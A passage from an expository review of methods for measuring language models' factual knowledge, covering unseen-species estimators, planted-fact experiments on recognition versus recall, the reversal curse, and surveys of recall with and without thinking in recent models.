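To see why, pick one of the n samples at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if its item appears in none of the other samples, which is true of n₁ of the n samples. If 100 items appear exactly once in 1,000 samples, the next sample has about a 10% chance of being new. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculates that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.608/n, so the typical error for 1,000 samples is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

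The estimate is less useful for very small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to one prompt could have. If no meaning appears exactly once in the sample, the formula implies that no meanings are missing. If every answer has a different meaning, the estimated missing mass is 100% and the formula for the total number of meanings is undefined.

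Missing mass also leaves open how many items are missing, since 10% could be one fairly common item or thousands of rare ones. Good and Toulmin proposed an estimate of the number in 1956. The problem came from butterflies, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping them in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. Alternately adding and subtracting his counts gives the answer:

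118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a new sample t times the size of the old one, the general formula is

U(t) = t n₁ − t² n₂ + t³ n₃ − …

where n₂ is the number of items seen twice, and so on. The formula follows from assuming that each item turns up independently at its own constant rate. An item that we expect to see λ times in the first sample is absent from it with probability e^(−λ) and present in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The chance of both is

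e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …)

The probability of seeing the item exactly i times in the first sample is e^(−λ) λⁱ/i!, so each term on the right is one of these probabilities multiplied by a power of t. Summing over all items turns the probabilities into expected counts, which the examiner can replace with the observed counts.

Suppose a model's answers include 100 items once, 40 twice, 15 three times and none more often. Doubling the sample should produce about 100 − 40 + 15 = 75 new items. For an additional sample t times the size of the original, the formula predicts 100t − 40t² + 15t³ new items, and the term with the highest power of t dominates as t grows. The prediction is 12,000 new items at t = 10 and 14.6 million at t = 100. If one more item had appeared four times, the prediction at t = 100 would be minus 85 million.

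Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted stabilized the series by giving the later terms less weight. They multiplied the term for items seen i times by the probability of at least i successes in k trials, each with a success probability of 1/(t + 1). They applied this kind of analysis to Shakespeare's vocabulary and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his works, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts.

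Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates work for values of t up to the order of log n, and that no method works for every distribution beyond that. With n = 600,000 samples, the natural logarithm of n is about 13, but the theorem describes how the limit grows and doesn't give an exact cutoff.

Even shorter extrapolations can give false confidence. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) calculated 95% prediction intervals for a closely related smoothed estimate, using 1,000 initial samples and 5,000 new ones. The intervals contained the true number only 15% of the time for words from *Hamlet* and almost never for American surnames. Intervals from Eriksson's own estimator contained it about 95% of the time in both cases.

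### The seen knowledge ratio

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the smoothed estimate to language models. Their method, KnowSum, prompts a model many times, discards answers that fail a check against an outside source, merges different names for the same item, and counts how often each item appears. It then estimates how many new items would appear in 100 times as many answers. The seen knowledge ratio is

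items seen / (items seen + estimated unseen items)

They tested nine models, all since superseded. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorem names and 3,000 times for a list of 50 disease names. The theorem figures below count only names that include the word "theorem".

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
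| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
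| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

The estimates change some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has a higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare in its answers. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. That doesn't fit the theorem results, where seven of the nine ratios are above 50%.

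The lower ratios come mostly from the other tasks, which are further from factual recall. In one, models wrote search queries for biomedical papers, with ratios of 20–31%. In another, they answered biomedical questions, with ratios of 10–15%. The prompts for those questions already contained the relevant text, and a correct answer earned credit for every keyword attached to the source documents, so the result does not measure knowledge stored in the models' parameters. In two others, models suggested possible uses of language models and dream jobs for a language model. Most ratios there were 21–24%.

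### Do the assumptions hold?

The biggest problem is the distance of the extrapolation. Li and colleagues checked their estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting it. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. They chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. However, the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data. With k = 8, a typical setting in the study, it approaches

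8n₁ − 28n₂ + 56n₃ − 70n₄ + 56n₅ − 28n₆ + 8n₇ − n₈

as t grows. The plateau is therefore not evidence that a model has run out of things to name.

A different assumption can change the answer several times over. Suppose that 70% of the distinct items have appeared only once and that the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. For long extrapolations of this kind, Eriksson estimates the number of new items as

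items seen × ((1 + t)^0.7 − 1)

At t = 100, this gives about 24 new items for each one seen, or a seen knowledge ratio of 4%. The smoothed formula with k = 6 gives about three new items for each one seen, or a ratio of 24%. This is close to the results of the two creative tasks, which used the same k. Nobody has shown that the models' answers follow this power law, so 4% is not necessarily a better estimate than 24%.

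The derivation also assumes that items appear independently, but the theorems came in lists of 20. A model that has just named one result in topology may be more likely to name another. Models also rarely repeat a name within a list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in 30,000 lists.

Eriksson studies items that arrive in independent sets, where items within a set may depend on each other. If the sets can be arbitrarily large, prediction may be hopeless. For example, if all the animals in a region live in one cave, an expedition finds either all of them or none. If set size is limited, the original Good–Toulmin formula still works for t up to 1, though less precisely. With 1,000 items seen and 200 new ones expected in a doubled sample, Eriksson's bound on the typical error rises from about 35 for single items to about 200 for sets of 20. Dependence within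 sets is therefore manageable when doubling the sample, but these results don't show that it is manageable for t = 100.

The method also depends on removing invented items reliably. Li and colleagues accepted a theorem if they could match its name to an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki. "List of Theorems" and "Theorem" were both among Mistral's eight most frequent accepted answers and together made up about 5% of the total. Frequent errors like these have little effect on the estimate, but with k = 8 and t = 100, each false item that appears only once adds itself and about 7.7 unseen items. Fifty of them would add more than 400, a third of GPT-4o's estimated total for theorems. An overly strict check would make the estimate too low by discarding real but obscure theorems.

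Some of the estimates contradict each other. Every theorem is also a mathematical concept, yet the study estimates that Gemini knows 515 theorems but only 478 mathematical concepts in total. The figures for DeepSeek are 241 and 203. The study also estimates that Mistral knows 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only what more prompts of the same kind would produce. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of items seen and the estimated total, although the weights had not changed. Qwen's ratio of 100% for diseases means that further lists should contain nothing new, but Qwen might still recognize diseases it never lists. The study checked disease names against a database of 11,872 diseases. Asking about each one by name would take about four times the 3,000 prompts that each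 model received, and would test all of them without extrapolation.

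## Training experiments with planted facts

Asking a model about all 11,872 diseases by name would show which ones it recognizes, but not why it fails on the rest. A disease may have appeared in its training text once, a thousand times or never. People outside the company that developed a model can rarely tell how often a real fact appeared, and there is so much text that counting is hard even for those who have it.

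Correct answers are also ambiguous. A model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or read the same question and answer on a quiz page. Researchers avoid both problems by planting facts. They invent a fact, train a model on it and then test the model, so they know exactly what it read and how often. As Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented facts can also be independent of each other, so a model can't work one out from the rest.

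### Measuring recall and recognition on the same facts

Davidson and colleagues planted facts to find out whether models learn to recognize a fact before they can recall it. They describe each fact by a subject x, a relation r and a correct answer y*, and write ỹ for a wrong answer. The generation utility is the average probability that the model produces the correct answer:

U_G = E[P(y* | x, r)]

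Here E means the average over all the facts. The verification utility is the average probability of a correct judgement:

U_V = E[(1 − α) P(accept | x, r, y*) + α P(reject | x, r, ỹ)]

As before, α is the share of false statements, and the corrected score is U_V − max(α, 1 − α). Suppose a model accepts 90% of true statements and rejects 70% of false ones. If half the statements are false, U_V is 0.80 and the corrected score is 0.30. If only one in ten is false, U_V rises to 0.88 but the corrected score falls to −0.02, so a program that accepted everything would score slightly higher.

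When a model judges its own answers, α is its error rate, 1 − U_G. If the same model recalls 40% of the facts, it judges its own answers correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, assuming its own mistakes are no harder to reject than other wrong answers.

In the training experiments, Davidson and colleagues report verification accuracy with equal weight on true and false statements. A model that has learned nothing therefore scores about 50 points higher on verification than on recall, because it can guess whether a statement is true but is very unlikely to guess an invented name. Evidence for a real gap has to come from models that score well above 50% on verification while their recall is still near zero.

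### 150 invented facts and eight models

The researchers invented 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained the models on these sentences alone, with no questions or true-or-false judgements.

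The researchers used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. They started with finished chat models and continued training all of the weights.

After each epoch (one pass through the training sentences), the researchers asked each model for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. They also asked whether "Hoibalbali" was the correct answer and, separately, whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "true" would be wrong half the time. They used control questions to check whether the models had started to connect Hoibalbali with every disease. For example, a model had to reject it as a cure for malaria. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its level before training.

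However, the false statements may have been too easy to reject. Those described in the paper's appendix always pair the invented drug with a real disease. A model could reject Hoibalbali as a malaria cure because of what it had already learned about malaria, and accept the true statement because the two strange names had appeared together in training. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing one invented drug with another's disease because they thought such a question had no clear answer. Their results therefore don't show how soon a model can distinguish Hoibalbali from a close distractor.

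### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

In all eight models, recognition developed before recall, and this order held in nearly every category. For a time, a model could judge statements well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training.

The training loss, the usual measure of progress, is the average of −log p over the tokens in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It could fall steadily while this gap opened, peaked and closed, so nobody could have located the gap from the loss.

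Davidson and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Song and colleagues, who found no gap when Qwen 2 answered questions from Natural Questions, a standard factual benchmark. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts had appeared in Qwen 2's training data often enough for the gap to close. That is plausible, but checking it would require knowing how often they appeared.

In the next phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the planted facts fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the planted facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as recall fell, and kept rising after recognition had levelled off. A developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that the models were still forgetting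 the facts, even though their ability to recognize them was fairly stable.

Finally, the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. After this phase, models gave the new answer but accepted both. The training text did not include the information that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports often leave this out too.

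Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, because one of the training sentences calls Hoibalbali "a cure" for the disease, and a disease can have two cures. The contradiction is clearer for a fact that can have only one answer at a time, such as who holds an office. A model can accept a statement because it once learned it, even if it would no longer generate it.

The researchers controlled the content and timing of the training text, so they can attribute these changes to it. With more exposure, the models recognized facts before they could recall them, and training on unrelated text damaged recall more than recognition. It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary training, because the models were small by current standards and were trained on the facts after their main training, in short sentences that stated each fact outright. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the gap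 would be larger with messier text. They found a similar pattern in commercial models, where they could only estimate exposure from how widely people write about a topic.

### Remembering whole sentences

Orhan (2023) had already found the same order in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, using whole sentences and much closer distractors. He trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing them each sentence one to three times. He counted a success when a studied sentence had a lower loss than a new one. Like reading the energy of a Hopfield network, this test doesn't require the model to state an answer in words.

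After a single exposure, almost all the models recognized nearly every sentence. They made more mistakes when the distractor was a paraphrase or the same sentence with one word changed, such as "duty" for "obligation". This fits the theory that close distractors require more stored information, although accuracy remained very high.

For the recall test, Orhan gave the models the first half of each sentence and had them continue it. Their completions were far from perfect after one exposure, but after three, most models completed ordinary sentences almost perfectly, and the best also did well on random words and scrambled letters.

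He then trained one of the models, GPT-J, on news sentences. Its recall of the studied sentences dropped sharply within about ten weight updates, then declined slowly, and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Its recall of random word sequences fell to chance within about ten updates, but the model could still tell the sequences it had studied from new ones. A recall test alone would not have detected this memory.

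After about 20,000 runs, Orhan chose the training settings that gave the best memory performance, so one exposure may not be enough in ordinary training. His recognition test also measures whether a model has seen a particular wording, not whether it can tell if a statement is true, so a model should recognize a false sentence it has read as well as a true one.

### Stored facts that questions cannot bring out

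Other factors matter besides the number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton and worked at Meta. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

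When each person had one biography, the models could reproduce the details almost perfectly as they came up in the text. But on average they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, mostly those about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters did no better, even after training on each biography 1,350 times. Varying the text made a large difference.

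| Training text for each person | Correct answers to test questions |
|---|---|
| One biography, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read the facts from the model's hidden states. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer almost every time from the hidden state just before the company's name, but only 2% of the time from earlier ones. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences about birthplace and university, so a question that contained only Anya's name lacked the necessary cues. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could read nearly every fact as soon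 as the full name had appeared.

The model encodes facts from a single biography, since it can reproduce them in their original context, but an examiner who asks direct questions will conclude that they are missing. Further training on similar questions doesn't help the model answer with these facts. An examiner with token probabilities could probably still detect them by comparing the probability of the original biography with that of a copy that names a different employer. Allen-Zhu and Li did not run this recognition test.

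Two other changes to the training helped. When training included the questions about half the people alongside the biographies from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A model's ability to answer a question about one person therefore depends partly on its training data about others.

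### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which training text presents a fact can make the fact inaccessible, even when the wording varies. In the experiment behind the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for some, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while the description came first for others. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each.

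The largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but almost never when the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so token probabilities would not have revealed the fact either. More paraphrases, larger models and extra examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. The failure can't be due to rare or badly worded text, because the experimenters had written all of it.

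In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with six newer open models and added multiple-choice questions. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Find the description for a name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Find the name for a description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
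| Description first | Find the description for a name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Find the name for a description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row changes what we should conclude from the original experiment. The models could hardly ever produce the name, but they often picked it from a list, so they had stored the connection. When the options include the names, a model can check which description goes with each name, which is the direction it learned.

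The last row is an exception to the rule that recognition is easier than recall. The models produced the right name for most descriptions but did no better than guessing when that name was one of four options. When Lin and colleagues asked some of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although its training text named Uriah Hawthorne. The model had learned to go from the description to the name, but the options led it to go from a name to the description. Like the people in Tulving and Thomson's word-memory experiment, the models had a less useful cue in the recognition test than in the recall test.

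The reversal curse also depends on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a GLM model, which learns by filling in missing text, answered reversed questions with about 80% accuracy, while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The curse therefore results from ordinary left-to-right training, and failure on a reversed question is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

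### Tracing real facts through an open training corpus

Planted facts are unlike most of a model's training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used real facts and looked for them in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the full training text. They counted exact matches for the names of people, places and concepts, then had another model write four-option questions from the passages. They compared frequent names with names that appeared exactly once. For facts that couldn't have been in the training data, they used questions about events after March 25, 2025.

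The researchers measured accuracy, how often a model chose the same option in repeated samples, and how often it correctly judged its own answers. They trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect answers using the hidden states, and used SAPLMA, another method that predicts correctness from internal activations. The results for the smallest and largest models show where these measures disagree.

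| Measure | 7B, frequent names | 7B, rare names | 32B, frequent names | 32B, rare names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 87% | 54% | 92% | 68% |
| Consistency | 93% | 74% | 97% | 82% |
| Linear probe | 82% | 84% | 72% | 84% |
| SAPLMA | 91% | 76% | 93% | 79% |
| Judging its own answers | 25% | 43% | 92% | 67% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the smallest model encodes rare facts that it fails to express, because the linear probe scores 84% and the model's answers only 54%. But these scores measure different things. The probe may be detecting uncertainty, which would help it predict that an answer is wrong even if the network didn't encode the right one. SAPLMA, which also uses internal activations, scores 15 points lower for rare names than for frequent ones. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values across measures and rely on rankings instead, but rankings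 don't show what the probe detects either.

The paper also describes the result for rare names as recognition without recall, but its accuracy figures for seen facts come from multiple-choice questions, which test recognition. Without open questions about the same facts, the study can't show how large the gap between recognition and recall is.

The self-judgement results should be compared with the score a model would get by giving the same judgement every time. The largest model judged its own answers correctly 84% of the time on questions from academic texts in its training data, which the authors take as evidence of real self-knowledge. But 83% of its answers were correct, so it could have scored 83% by calling every answer correct. On one set of questions about later events, it scored 55%, but would have scored 56% by calling every answer incorrect.

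The smallest model scored 28% on the academic questions and 61% on the later events. Ye and colleagues attribute these scores to overconfidence, but a model that labeled all its answers wrong would have scored about 24% and 66%. The scores therefore fit a model that labels most of its answers wrong, whether or not they are. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

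Exposure made a large difference. The largest model correctly answered 80–83% of questions about seen material and about 44% of those about later events. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. To remove facts the models might have picked up earlier, they discarded every question about later events that any of the three models answered correctly in open form at least once in 11 attempts. This also removed questions with easily guessed answers. A gap remained without this filter, though its size varied.

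Counting names in a corpus is less precise than planting facts. A name may appear only once while the corpus states the same fact elsewhere in other words, which exact matching misses. Questions about rare names may also be harder for reasons unrelated to how often the name appears in training. In a planting experiment, researchers can give one model a fact once and another model the same fact a thousand times, then ask both the same question.

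## Surveys of what released models can recall and recognize

Outsiders can't control how often a given fact appears in the training data of GPT-5 or Gemini 3, so researchers test what such models have stored by asking them about real facts. Two surveys from 2026 used both recall and recognition tests.

### Ten questions about each fact

The broader survey is the one by Calderon and colleagues, who built a benchmark called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. They chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it. The benchmark has 2,150 facts. One of them is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. For each fact there are ten tests:

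- Two context tests. The model reads the article up to "along with bassist" and has to continue it, or reads the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name.
- Four open questions without the article. Two wordings ask for the bassist, and two ask for the band.
- Four multiple-choice versions of the open questions, each with four options.

The researchers collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models in the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1 with thinking, meaning that it reasoned before answering, and eight times without. The Gemini and GPT-5 models have a built-in thinking mode. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 to reason step by step instead.

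The grade for a question q is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5, which requires at least five correct answers when all eight count. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two context tests without thinking. It knows a fact if it passes all four open questions.

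### Five profiles

These definitions sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for five of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
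| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall: encoded and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts in the benchmark and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but did not know 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded but did not know 34%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but the detailed results support 26–34%.) With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2, though newer, encoded and knew fewer facts than GPT-5.

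Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the accuracy of the strongest models. The size of the gap between encoding and knowing facts depends partly on their definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests to encode a fact but all four knowledge tests to know it. If a model had an independent 85% chance of passing each test, it would encode 98% of the facts but know only 52%, even though all the tests were equally hard.

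Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. An examiner who asked only the direct questions, which follow the direction of the Wikipedia text, would still find a substantial gap, but would conclude that GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of encoded facts without thinking, instead of 35%.

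In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. From the smallest model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and finally 47% in the 27B model. The researchers also argue that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better. Recall failures did rise from 13% to 32%, but the larger models had many more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

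In 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more conversational ones, the researchers found no significant difference in the pass rate. Two wordings can have the same overall pass rate even if the model fails on different facts with each, so this result is consistent with the earlier example of a model that switched between Berlin and Hamburg.

### Clues in the context

The context in WikiProfile has a median length of 100 words, which may be enough for a model to work out an answer it never stored. If so, the encoding figures are too high, and some apparent recall failures involve facts the model lacks.

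Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the context and turned off thinking to limit how far a model could reason its way to it. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the benchmark and to screen the sentences for endings that were easy to guess. Its instructions ruled out "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", for example, because "South Africa" follows from the city. Three rounds of checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidates, and later filters removed many more. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so the models weren't passing by varying their guesses until most were right.

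A model could still make the same good guess eight times. The screening instructions include, as a suitable example, a passage about a stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event. A reader who had never heard of the stadium might well guess the answer, the first modern Olympics.

As a rough check, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the context seldom gives the answer away to a model that can read English but knows little else. A larger model can guess better by combining the context with many related facts. Researchers could measure this advantage by giving the models similar passages about events after their training ended, but none of the precautions includes such a test.

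The context may also help a model retrieve something it has stored, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. An examiner can't distinguish such retrieval from inference by looking only at a correct completion.

The high encoding figures were also measured on easy facts, taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. These paragraphs cover fairly prominent information, which other websites often repeat. Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other sources.

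### Rare facts and reverse questions

The researchers measured a fact's popularity by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For this model, most of the difference was in recall, whereas earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to models not having stored them.

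Page visits measure how many people read about a subject, not how often it appears in training text, so the comparison can't show how many exposures a model needs to recall or recognize a fact. The result is consistent with the planting experiments, in which models needed more exposure to recall a fact than to recognize it.

All but one of the models had lower recall on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, however, the reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always recall it in reverse.

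Lin and colleagues' training experiments suggest another explanation. The model may check for each band on the list whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which follows the original text's direction from band to bassist. If so, success on the multiple-choice version shows that the model stored the fact, but not that it stored a link from the bassist to the band.

One of the published reverse questions is also easier than it looks. It asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about either band. If many reverse questions have options like this, it would help explain why nine models did better on them.

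### How thinking helps recall

The facts in WikiProfile need no chain of reasoning, but thinking still helped models recall them. In models with a built-in thinking mode, 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known became known with thinking, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded.

Thinking could help in at least three ways. It could make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often. It could let the model infer the answer, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it could help the model retrieve a stored answer that the question alone didn't bring out.

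The Gemini and GPT-5 models became more consistently correct, which variety alone does not explain. Variety would make models produce at least one correct answer more often, but it would not make them more consistent. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, fit this pattern. They produced at least one correct answer more often but were less consistent. Training for thinking may therefore matter, though these model families also differ in size and data.

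Inference is harder to separate from retrieval. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval as the explanation because the facts are simple and most of the gains involve encoded facts. But a model that has stored one fact about Oasis has probably stored related facts too, and these would also help it infer the answer. The comparison with facts that weren't encoded also rests on few cases in the strongest models, with only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

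Thinking added 20 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones. This narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5, but recall of rare facts also had more room to improve. Thinking recovered 55% of the rare facts that the model had encoded but failed to recall, compared with 73% of the popular ones. Thinking also raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two.

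*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, which shares two authors with the WikiProfile paper, similarly found that reasoning let models recall simple facts that were otherwise effectively out of reach. In a post about that work, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) identify two mechanisms. First, every extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers, which can help whatever the tokens contain. Second, the model may write down related facts that make the right answer more probable, much as the context does in WikiProfile.

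The second mechanism can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues found that models were more likely to give a wrong final answer when they invented facts while reasoning. They improved accuracy by favouring reasoning in which none of the stated facts were invented.

Models may be able to recall still more with better reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two standard sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models reasoned in the way that best helped recall only when they received the instruction. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall. So if GPT-5 fails to recall a fact with its default thinking, it may still be able to recall it with a different prompt or further training.

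### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The second survey, part of Davidson and colleagues' study, covers commercial models. The researchers couldn't control these models' training data, so they compared kinds of facts that people write about more or less often. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 closing values of the S&P 500 share index, 50 scores from NBA basketball games and 40 draws of the Mega Millions lottery. They expected the index to have the most coverage and the lottery the least.

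One survey tested whether three sizes of model from each of two families, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, could produce each fact, accept a true statement of it and reject a false one. In the false statements, the index was off by up to 2%, the basketball scores by one to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20.

For the oldest and least covered facts, the models often could neither recall the answer nor judge it reliably. For somewhat better-covered facts, they could judge statements reliably but not yet produce the answers. For recent, well-covered facts, they could do both. The index reached this last stage earliest, basketball reached it later, and the lottery never fully did. The training experiments showed the same sequence, but here the researchers assumed the amount of coverage instead of counting it. Older facts may also be harder for other reasons, such as the order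 of the training data.

Partly stored information also helps more with recognition than with recall. A model that has stored the index to within 1% can often reject a value that is 2% off, but it lacks the precision to produce the right number.

### Settling a dispute

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games from around that time, GPT-5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob each ask it to judge their own version, and the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

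| Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% |

Davidson and colleagues use this example to show that asking a model for a judgement can work better than asking it for the answer. The judgement settles the dispute correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 2.4% of the time.

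The two verdicts come from the same model and are about the same game, so they may well be related. Depending on how they are related, the same 80% and 88% could give a 68% to 80% chance of a correct settlement and a zero to 12% chance of a wrong one. The advantage over the open question therefore holds even if the verdicts are related, but the very low risk of a wrong settlement depends on their being independent.

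Two people who consult different models may get conflicting answers. On average across the three kinds of fact, either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not both, answered 23% of the open questions correctly. GPT-5.4 was right in 15% of these cases and Gemini in the rest.

Agreement between the models is not strong confirmation either. On statements about the share index, both models were wrong together two to three times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

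### Correcting recognition scores for guessing

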